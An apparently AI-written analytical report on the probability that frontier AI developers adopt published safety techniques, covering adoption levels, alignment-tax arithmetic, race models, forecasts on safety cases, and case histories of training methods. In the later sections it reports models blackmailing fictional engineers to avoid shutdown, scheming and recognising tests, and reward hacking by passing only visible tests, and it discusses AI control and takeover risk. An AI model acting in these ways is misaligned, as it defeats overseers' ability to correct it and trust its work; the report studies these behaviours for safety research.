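# How likely frontier AI developers are to adopt a published safety technique

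## What it means for a developer to adopt a safety technique

A safety technique is a published method for making an AI model safer or assessing how safe it is. It can be a training method, a safeguard around the finished product, a test, or a form of monitoring. Universities, non-profits and AI companies publish many such techniques, but a technique lowers risk only if the companies that build the most capable models use it. Any estimate of the probability that they will must specify which companies count, how much they must use the technique, and by what date.

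### The developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There is no agreed list of these companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists six members of the Forum, an industry non-profit that admits firms able to develop or deploy such models at scale: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, graded nine companies on safety in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It left out Amazon and Microsoft and added xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta,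 Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three groups.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. However, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out the law, still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices the state has to make.

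A technique's adoption rate depends on which list of developers is used. If only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use a technique, half of the Forum's members have adopted it, but only a third of the companies that the Future of Life Institute grades have.

### Techniques, frameworks and system cards

A simple example of a safety technique is a classifier, a program that screens exchanges between a model and its users and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026, to stop people from using the model for certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's *System Card* (2026) that the classifiers will also block some harmless or borderline requests, because the company chose a wide margin of safety.

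Those lost requests are a safety cost, meaning the money, computing power, time or usefulness that a technique's user gives up. Researchers often call this the alignment tax. In *Alignment Tax*, Markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, the safe version of a system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to release the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its performance. They expect the real tax to fall in between, and they credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with it: companies and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it.

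Developers sometimes reduce the drawbacks of a safety technique and sometimes accept them. Anthropic says that the next version of its model, Fable 5.2, triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats the company's figure. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also accepted a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model to strengthen safety and security, and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies.

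A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, which could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, it also promises safeguards during development. Each is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a certain measure if a model reaches a certain threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the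 company would halt development.

A company can follow its safety framework fully without adopting a particular published technique. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires safeguards that reduce a risk far enough but doesn't specify which safeguards to use. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found commitments so vague that outsiders have trouble determining whether a company kept them. Companies also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

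For individual techniques, the more useful document is usually the system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model could help people make known biological or chemical weapons but falls short of the threshold for novel ones, and that Anthropic released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), hallucinations, and whether the model obeys restrictions. California requires developers to publish a transparency report with every new frontier model, and a system card can serve as that report.

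But the company writes its own card, and some outsiders dispute its conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Anthropic that its November 2026 model stays below the threshold for novel biological weapons. He disagrees with Anthropic about the threshold for AI speeding up AI research, because METR had just estimated that AI was making this research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly 3 times. So a card is fairly good evidence that a company applied a safeguard, but weaker evidence that the safeguard was enough.

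### Levels of use

"Adopted" can mean at least these things:

- **Trial use.** The developer tests the technique internally or in a research paper, but no released model depends on it.
- **Production use.** The developer applies the technique to at least one released frontier model.
- **Standard practice.** The developer applies the technique to every model that the technique is for, and keeps doing so when it is costly.

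An example shows how much the definition of adoption matters. Suppose a university group publishes a "plan check" in January 2025 for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. Before an agent does anything irreversible, such as deleting a database, a second model compares the planned action with the user's request and stops the agent if they do not match.

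This hypothetical example has six frontier developers. Developer P tests the plan check in-house in June 2025 and builds it into one released coding agent in February 2026. Developer Q publishes a paper on it in October 2025 and does nothing more. Developer R ignores it until May 2026, when it ships the check in one product. Developer S ships it in September 2025, extends it to all of its agents in March 2026, and keeps it after customers complain that their tasks take 15% longer. Developers T and U never use it.

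| Number of developers (of six) that have reached | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial use or higher | 3 | 4 |
| Production use or higher | 1 | 3 |
| Standard practice | 0 | 1 |

Whether the industry has adopted the plan check depends on what counts as adoption. If adoption means trial use by three developers, the industry has adopted it by the end of 2025. If it means production use by three developers, the industry has not adopted it by then but has a year later. If it means standard practice at three developers, the industry has not adopted it by either date. The inventors can truthfully tell a funder that four of the six leading companies have taken up their work, even though five of the six do not reliably use it.

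An adoption probability is the chance that a named developer, or a stated number of developers, reaches a stated level of use of the technique by a stated date. Nobody can check a forecast afterwards if it leaves out any of these.

Standard practice is the hardest level to observe. A developer committed to a technique behaves just like one that merely finds it convenient, until keeping the technique becomes burdensome. Whether a technique is standard practice also depends on which models it is meant for. Anthropic offers the model behind Fable 5.1 to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.1, with more permissive safeguards. Mythos 5.1 counts against standard practice if the strict classifiers are meant for every copy of a model that capable, but not if they are meant only for products open to the general public.

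### Adoption in an expected-value estimate

The adoption probability matters because it enters directly into how much good one can expect from a piece of safety research:

*expected risk reduction = chance that the technique works × chance that developers adopt it if it works × reduction in risk if they adopt it*

Suppose techniques A and B both work, so the first factor is 1 for each. Technique A would cut the risk by 30%, but it is expensive, and its adoption probability is 0.10. Technique B would cut the risk by only 10%, but its adoption probability is 0.50. The expected cut is 0.10 × 30% = 3% of today's risk for A and 0.50 × 10% = 5% for B. B's expected cut is larger unless A's adoption probability is above about 0.17.

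The same arithmetic shows the value of making a technique less burdensome to adopt. If engineering work reduced the burden of using A enough to raise its adoption probability from 0.10 to 0.20, its expected cut would rise from 3 points to 6, the same gain as doubling the technique's effect. Uncertainty about whether a technique works matters just as much. If B had only a 60% chance of working, its expected cut would fall to 3 points, equal to A's at an adoption probability of 0.10.

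The adoption probability and the risk reduction in the formula have to refer to the same level of use. It would be a mistake to multiply the chance that one developer puts A into one product by the 30% cut in risk that would follow if every developer made it standard practice. The adoption probability is also conditional on the technique working. Most published techniques presumably never become good enough to use, so the share of all published techniques that developers adopt will tend to understate the chance that they adopt one that works. Estimating this probability requires a record of past cases.

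The expected cut in risk can also include partial adoption, by adding up the possible outcomes. Suppose A has a 0.10 chance of full adoption, which would cut the risk by 30%, and a 0.20 chance of adoption in a reduced form, which would cut it by 5%. The expected cut is then 0.10 × 30% + 0.20 × 5% = 4%, still below B's.

Cost-effectiveness models can stop before the adoption step. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned a set of models to compare programmes that bring people into the field, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies them to student programmes. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is roughly one year of work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). The formula multiplies a participant's expected weight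 as a researcher by their ability, then sums over a 60-year career, taking into account the hours worked, the relevance of the topic, the person's productivity, a discount for later work, and the chance that they stay in AI.

In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60, so the expected research time per person is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 years. Without the programme they would work on topics irrelevant to safety, so all of that time counts as gain. The programme therefore adds 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars. With realistic inputs, the estimate is 140 research years per million dollars for a student group at a top university and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students.

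The calculation stops at research years and has no term for the chance that a developer uses what the researchers find. An analyst could include that chance in the relevance weight, but readers could not then see it or dispute it. The omission may matter little for the models' own purpose, because the ranking of programmes would stay the same if all their findings were equally likely to be adopted. It matters more when programmes steer people towards different kinds of research. The calculation treats two programmes as equal if each produces 100 research years. But if developers adopt the results of one kind of research with probability 0.10 and of the other with probability 0.50, the second programme is worth five times as much, other things being equal. Factors of this sort can change the totals a great deal. When the modellers added productivity, departures from the field and the time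 discount, the figure for the student group fell from 2,800 research years per million dollars to 140.

### How implementation fails

Implementation failure means that a technique works in research but developers never use it, use it in a weakened form, or drop it. In the invented case, T and U never use the plan check and Q goes no further than a paper, so the technique doesn't reduce risk at these companies. Suppose R checks only one irreversible action in twenty to save computing power. R's system card can still mention a plan check, but most of the benefit is gone. If P removes the check in 2027 because a competitor's agent is faster, P will have had the benefit for about a year, yet a forecast only of whether P would ever use the check in production would count as a success.

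Some techniques do not work outside the laboratory, and developers sometimes drop a method because they have a better one, so not every unused technique should count as a failure.

Outsiders can detect some failures to adopt a technique fully more easily than others. If a company drops a technique, there may be a gap between one system card and the next. If it never used the technique, its cards won't mention it, but they may also omit techniques that the company tried. Weakening is the hardest to detect because the technique keeps its name while its settings change. California requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which helps outsiders notice weakened promises. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports an accusation that Anthropic, OpenAI,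 Google DeepMind and Meta weakened theirs. But the 30-day rule applies to changes in the framework, and a developer can weaken a safeguard without changing its framework.

It can also be unclear whether a change weakens a safeguard. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 target the same risky exchanges as those on Fable 5, except that Anthropic now lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. People run such searches both to fix software and to break into it, so whether Anthropic weakened the safeguard or corrected it depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from the change.

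## What arguments and expert forecasts predict about adoption

### Paying a safety cost or lowering it

Most reasoning about adoption starts from the idea that the more developers must give up to use a safety technique, the fewer will use it. Christiano's two approaches are to make developers willing to accept this sacrifice and to reduce it. According to markovial and Dakara, advocates can persuade developers one at a time or help groups of them coordinate to accept the sacrifice together. Researchers can reduce the sacrifice by speeding up work on the algorithms that are already easiest to align with the goals people intend, or by making other existing algorithms easier to align.

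A developer willing to accept a 5% slowdown for the sake of safety would reject a technique that slows it by 10%. If researchers halve the slowdown, every developer with that tolerance can adopt the technique without becoming willing to accept a larger one. Persuasion, by contrast, has to succeed at each company separately. Coordination could also help, because a developer that would never accept a 10% slowdown alone might accept it if its rivals did too. The adoption probabilities of different companies therefore probably rise and fall together for techniques that cause large slowdowns.

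### A developer's own concern and outside pressure

This reasoning assumes that developers compare techniques by how much risk they remove. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines when that is true. In its model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. A developer acting on its own concern for safety chooses the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost, while one under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff chooses whatever satisfies them.

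A hypothetical developer choosing among five measures illustrates the difference. Each measure slows its work, reduces the risk of a catastrophe, and earns some credit with outsiders who follow AI only loosely. These effects are additive across measures.

| Measure | Slowdown | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Credit with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents inside the company | 2% | 4 | 1 |
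| Tests for sabotage by the model | 3% | 3 | 2 |
| Filtering of dangerous training data | 5% | 4 | 1 |
| Published audit report | 4% | 1 | 8 |
| Filter for offensive output | 3% | 1 | 6 |

If the developer acts on its own concern and accepts a slowdown of up to 10%, it picks the monitoring, the sabotage tests and the data filtering. Together they use the full 10% and cut the risk by 11 points, the largest reduction possible within that limit.

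Now suppose the developer doesn't worry about the risk but needs 14 points of credit to head off a hostile law. It can get them with the smallest slowdown, 7%, by combining the audit report with the filter for offensive output, which together cut the risk by 2 points. A developer concerned about the risk could have cut it by 8 points with the same slowdown by using monitoring and data filtering.

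The two developers also respond differently to a new technique. Suppose researchers publish one that cuts the risk by 6 points with a 5% slowdown, and outsiders haven't heard of it. The concerned developer replaces its data filtering with the new technique, which raises its total risk reduction to 13 points. The pressured developer ignores the technique, and would do so even if the slowdown were only 1%. Reducing the slowdown therefore encourages adoption only by a developer that already wants to reduce the risk.

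A developer can behave like the concerned one without being especially worried. Redwood Research describes a company that cares less about the risk but concedes a fixed amount to safety-minded employees, who might otherwise quit. It lets them choose the measures, and they will choose those that improve safety the most. At the other extreme, a developer shares the values and beliefs of the person who wants safety, but competitors force it to hurry. This developer already balances safety against speed as that person would. Pushing it to do still more for safety could do harm, for example by letting a more careless rival take the lead, so only better techniques would help.

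Redwood Research recommends considering how politically feasible each technique is when developers are under outside pressure. The burden on the company matters, but it may matter less than whether outsiders can understand the demand, which groups like it, and whether anyone can check that the company complied. Redwood is interested in AI control, which means techniques meant to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, partly because outsiders can test these safeguards more reliably than they can test whether training gave a model good goals.

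In theory, a regulator could restore efficient choices by capping the total risk and letting the company decide which measures to use. Redwood Research doubts this will happen. It expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover per year, and it thinks regulators who believed such a figure would demand far more drastic action than a cap. If a company did meet an official risk limit, Redwood Research would distrust the risk assessment.

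The essay presents no cases, so it doesn't show how often developers are in each position. It says both are likely to occur and that outside pressure is plausibly the more important. If so, a technique's cost per unit of risk removed predicts its adoption less well than researchers tend to assume.

### The argument that only cautious companies adopt

Some advocates of regulation think that voluntary adoption could make matters worse. They argue that cautious companies will slow down by adopting new safety techniques, which will let reckless companies that skip them pull ahead. If each of five new techniques slowed its users by 4%, a company that adopted them all would work at 0.96⁵, or about 82%, of the speed of a rival that adopted none. On this view, even a small lead grows, because a more capable model attracts more investment and helps to build its successor, so safety research ends up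 helping a reckless company to take the lead.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that safety techniques slow down the developers who use them. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some do the opposite. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. RLHF made models less toxic and much better at conversation and at following instructions, so a company that skipped it would have had a worse product. All the major developers adopted it, including some that, according to the essay, hardly seem to care about alignment.

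Commenters on the essay objected that RLHF still sacrifices some capability for safety. A model would probably be more capable if its developer told raters to reward only helpfulness and not harmlessness, and users do complain when models refuse requests. Because RLHF spread as a package, its popularity is weak evidence of whether companies would adopt a safety component that does nothing for the product. Another commenter pointed out that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while safe AI remains harder to build than dangerous AI.

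The argument also assumes that reckless companies keep racing regardless of what cautious ones do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, when one company slows its research, its rivals also slow down, but by less. One company's restraint therefore has some effect, though much less than a rule that binds everyone. In the baseline case, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research.

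Gan's model gives a more pessimistic result for increasing safety work without limiting research speed. At the start, each company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Forcing every company to devote 25% lowers the probability only to 53.6%, whereas a common limit on research speed lowers it to 4.1%. These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed.

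*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Both risk disaster once the more advanced company gets ahead of what is safe. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint can each be stable, because neither company gains by departing from whichever one they both expect. If real companies are in such a position, their adoption of costly measures depends a good deal on what they expect from each other, and a forecast based only on how cautious each company is would leave out those expectations.

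A developer's caution may depend on its competitive position. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, people played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk or their attitudes to risk. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations that the players lacked, so the result applies to them only loosely. But it suggests that a company that adopts a technique while ahead could drop it after losing the lead.

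Even if every developer adopted a safety technique, risk might fall less than expected. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which companies respond to safer technology by taking more risks, as some drivers do when they wear seat belts. Suppose a company runs a 10% risk of disaster and a new technique halves the risk of any given system. If the company builds the same system as before, its risk falls to 5%. But if competition pushes it to build a more powerful system, it might use the technique and still run a 9% risk. The extra risk-taking usually cancels part of the benefit and can cancel all of it. Modeling Cooperation considers a net rise in risk possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice.

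A company that already pushes performance as far as it can cannot respond this way, so it keeps the whole benefit. In the model, safety techniques therefore help most at the companies that care least about safety. Under the uneven-adoption argument, these companies are also the ones expected to refuse the techniques, so techniques that are easy to adopt are especially valuable.

Governments could try to offset the disadvantage of cautious companies by subsidising what AI developers need, such as computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that if one developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, subsidising it can be better for safety than subsidising any of the others, depending on how the companies' risks combine. Advocates of regulation prefer binding rules, which would spread a technique to every developer. But rules create the outside pressure that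 worries Redwood Research, because legislators have to choose techniques in advance, partly by what inspectors can verify.

The uneven-adoption argument is most convincing for techniques that require many resources and don't improve the product. For those, a forecaster should expect the same few companies to adopt each time, and an industry-wide average adoption rate would overstate the chance that the others adopt. The argument is weak for techniques that require few resources or improve the product.

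### Greenblatt's forecast about safety cases

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a forecast about one of the most demanding safety practices under discussion, the high-assurance safety case. This is a structured, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt suggested capping the total risk over the company's lifetime at 0.25%. He gave frontier developers less than a 20% chance of successfully making such a case if, within four years, they build and use the first AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. He also thought no company was likely to unilaterally hold back from building this AI merely because it couldn't make the case.

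One obstacle is security. The company would have to stop even the most capable governments from stealing the model, since a thief could misuse it. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage this in four years without crippling its productivity. Another obstacle is scheming, where a model pretends to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. Greenblatt thinks it will be hard to rule this out with tests. With very favourable evidence, which he considered about 15% likely, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to around 3%. The company would still have to cut that risk twelvefold to reach 0.25%.

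AI control might provide part of that reduction. Greenblatt estimated about a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve a tenfold reduction without becoming uncompetitive. Earlier AI systems could also speed up safety work. Under optimistic assumptions, he expected them to add the equivalent of six years of research, but about five of those years would come from systems so capable that the company would first need to show they weren't sabotaging the work.

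As a rough check, Greenblatt's own figures give a 9% chance (0.15 × 0.60) that the evidence is favourable and AI control succeeds, if the two are independent. Even then, the risk from scheming only falls to 0.3%, slightly above the limit, and the security problem remains. An estimate below 20% is consistent with this and leaves some room for other routes. But the result is sensitive to how likely scheming seems at the outset. Someone whose estimate would fall to 1% after favourable evidence needs only a fourfold reduction, and Greenblatt gave about a 75% chance that AI control can feasibly achieve that. He also thought that a case for a 5% limit would be more viable, although it would probably need the same level of security.

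Most of this concerns whether companies *can* make the safety case, so in the formula for expected risk reduction, it belongs largely to the chance that the technique works. It would therefore be a mistake to use "under 20%" as the probability that developers adopt a working classifier or a cheap form of monitoring.

Greenblatt doubts that a company would pause long enough to complete the safety case, because this might take many years and would end its position at the frontier. He thinks its leaders would probably consider themselves more responsible than their rivals and conclude that the world is safer if they keep competing. He agrees that a notably more responsible company often shouldn't pause, because it could use its powerful AI to reduce the danger from others. He added that few companies had officially said that slowing down might be good, and that none had committed to pausing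 by, for example, asking its employees to hold it to a clear policy.

Greenblatt expected companies to carry on even if they thought they were imposing a 5% existential risk per year. But he expected at least some to pause and make a public case about the danger if their leaders, and possibly employees, put the risk above 50%, though convincing them of this might take extremely clear evidence.

The main forecast can't be resolved yet. It covers the four years to January 2029 and is conditional on someone building the AI in question by then, so it can't be scored if nobody does. Some related predictions can already be compared with events. Greenblatt expected safety concerns to cause only short delays. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks fits this; a three-year pause would be 26 times as long. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards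 also fits Greenblatt's view, although it doesn't test his stated probability.

Greenblatt's remark that companies rarely spoke in favour of slowing down is out of date, though he had allowed that opinions might shift as AI became more capable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead competing developers, soon voiced support. So far the companies' joint promises have changed less than their leaders' statements. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

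Greenblatt's view has therefore been fairly accurate about what companies do and less accurate about what they say. But the evidence is a handful of events, chosen after the fact and mostly involving one company, so it can't show whether his percentages are well calibrated.

### Forecasts that depend on political will

Greenblatt later made the role of willingness explicit. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five futures in order of decreasing political will, each with less time to spend on safety:

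- In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of slow, controlled development with heavy investment in safety.
- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
- In Plan C, a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on it.
- In Plan D, the company as a whole has little interest, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.
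- In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the priority is to create more political will.

He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The 68-point gap reflects much more than the adoption of techniques, since Plan A also includes government action and years of extra time. Each figure is also conditional on its plan, so anyone who uses them in a prior has to estimate separately how likely each plan is.

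For someone developing a technique, the plans mostly indicate how much companies would give up for safety. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D. Under Plan C, a technique that takes a year to apply is too slow, however well it works. Under Plan D, a few employees must also be able to apply it with few resources and little help from management.

*Ten people on the inside*, by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, looks more closely at a company like the one in Plan D. About ten staff with a minimal budget work on the risk that a powerful model has harmful goals. Shlegeris thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially if they chose their work carefully. He recommends that researchers outside the company, who would be far more numerous, prepare work the ten can use. He also expects that if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, at least some will be as careless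 as this one.

Shlegeris has argued more generally that safety researchers spend too much effort on scenarios in which companies accept expensive and inconvenient measures. One reason he gives is that employees would make their company look reckless if they described accurately how little delay it would tolerate. The other is that outsiders who worry about AI fear that discussing less demanding measures will make low standards seem acceptable, and hope that a large demand will make a smaller one look reasonable. If he is right, public discussion overstates how much expense and inconvenience companies will accept, and forecasters who rely on it will be too optimistic about techniques that require a lot of either.

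This is his impression of the field, and he hasn't measured it. In the more recent Redwood Research essay, he now puts less weight on a few insiders with techniques that require little of their company, and more on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. This is a change in his view of where effort should go, not a prediction that companies will agree.

### What experts say companies should do

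Surveys of what experts recommend give a much more optimistic picture. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 experts replied, and about half of those worked at such companies.

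On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices had 98% agreement, including dangerous capability tests, pre-release risk assessments, and third-party model audits. Even the least popular proposal, that a company should notify competitors before releasing a powerful model, had a slightly positive average score of 0.4. Company staff agreed more strongly than other respondents, with an average score of 1.54 across all statements, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia.

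Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so their agreement is weak evidence that companies were about to adopt these practices. The statements were abstract, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that more specific wording would have lowered the agreement. Respondents didn't have to say how long a delay an audit would justify, or which product should wait for it. One statement, that a company should pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities, did imply a large sacrifice, and company staff agreed with it less than other respondents did, averaging 1.4 against 1.9. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and with groups this small it could easily be chance, but it runs against the staff's greater enthusiasm overall.

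Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in AI safety and governance, not the people who decide whether a developer adopts a practice. A safety researcher at OpenAI can support a practice that the company's leadership rejects. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew when selecting experts, and that those who replied may differ from those who didn't.

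A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, so majority agreement does little to help a forecaster distinguish the practices that companies will adopt from those they won't. Some of the agreement also came after companies had adopted the practices, because the researchers took part of their list from what companies were already doing.

The survey report gives some direct evidence of the gap between approving of a practice and using it. Respondents supported a chief risk officer, a risk committee on the board and an internal audit team, with average scores of 1.3 to 1.4. Schuett and colleagues found none of these at the leading companies, judging from public information. Almost all respondents (98%) wanted third-party audits of models. OpenAI had announced a plan to commission them, but the researchers found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

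## Case histories: training methods that were taken up or left unused

This section compares these predictions with what developers have done with eight well-known training methods. Developers have used five of them in released frontier models, and no developer has publicly confirmed using the other three in a product. A method's lag is the number of months from its publication to the release of the first model that used it, and is negative if the model came first.

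### Four methods that reached products

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017 after testing it on simulated robots and Atari games. In January 2022, 55 months later, OpenAI switched the default for customers who build on its models to InstructGPT, a family of models trained with RLHF to follow instructions.

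The lag for RLHF depends on which publication and which release are counted. OpenAI published its first work applying the method to language models in September 2019, only 28 months before InstructGPT became the default in January 2022. But according to OpenAI's later index of its models, the versions on sale that January had only been trained to imitate answers that people wrote or rated highly. The first version trained with full reinforcement learning came out in November 2022, which would make the lag 65 months if counted from the original RLHF paper of June 2017.

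Turning GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Scores on some standard language tests fell, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF training. People also preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

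RLHF has since become standard practice, but a developer can use it on every model and still not apply it to a growing part of what the models do. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening at Anthropic. When the company trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its data for teaching good conduct was ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using software tools. In tests where the models acted as agents, they sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues largely attribute this behavior to the missing examples.

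Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback used in training with feedback from a model. The model being trained criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and then a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better. Anthropic published the method in December 2022 and used it to train its first Claude model, released in March 2023. The method saves human labour, although Anthropic found that too much of this training made models harsh or preachy.

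Anthropic still listed reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its methods in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but its use of a constitution has changed a good deal. Kutasov and colleagues now also train models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) carries a licence that lets anyone use the text without asking, but it is less clear whether other developers use the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) includes constitutional AI among common approaches. However, it covers methods that the Forum's members "employ or research", so the listing doesn't prove that anyone but Anthropic uses it in a product.

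Deliberative alignment teaches a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) the text of its developer's safety rules, and trains it to recall and reason about the relevant rules before it responds. OpenAI published the method in December 2024, the same month it released the full version of o1, and said it had used the method on its o-series models, including o1. OpenAI reported that the method made o1 harder to jailbreak and reduced needless refusals, so it seems to have improved the product.

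OpenAI later tried the method on a harder problem. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), a review by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a joint project that used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to scheme. The training reduced signs of covert misbehaviour about 30-fold, but the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which may account for part of the improvement. Although OpenAI already used the same method to enforce its content rules, its use against scheming was a trial and shouldn't count as production use.

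Developers can also use classifiers or keyword searches to remove dangerous documents, such as those about making biological weapons, from the text on which they first train a model. No single paper introduced this practice, but two groups published controlled studies of it in August 2025. In Anthropic's study, filtering reduced a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would get 25%, without a noticeable loss in other subjects. The other study, by the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, found that filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training and that the missing knowledge was hard to restore with further training. OpenAI was already filtering by then. It said in August 2025 that it had reused the filters from GPT-4o, which it had released in May 2024, 15 months before the two studies.

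A less visible drawback of filtering is that it makes models less useful. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all the text that could help an attacker would severely reduce a model's value for medicine and computer security. Even with filtering, a model may reconstruct dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces, or a user may supply it in the prompt. Outsiders can't easily tell which other companies filter. For example, thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model is weaker in cyberattack and biology "in part by avoiding relevant training". Anthropic may have filtered the initial training text, or it may only have left certain exercises out of later training.

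### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is an easy way to train a model on flawed examples without teaching it their flaws. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training, then leaves it out when people use the model. In a simple demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

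The method probably works because a model that already behaves badly because it was told to is under less pressure to make that behaviour a habit. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. They trained a small model entirely on programs that cheat by returning the one answer a test checks for. The model learned to cheat, but it cheated less and wrote more correct programs when the training prompts included an instruction asking for code that passes only the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before training, probably because it had still learned proper code from the cheating examples.

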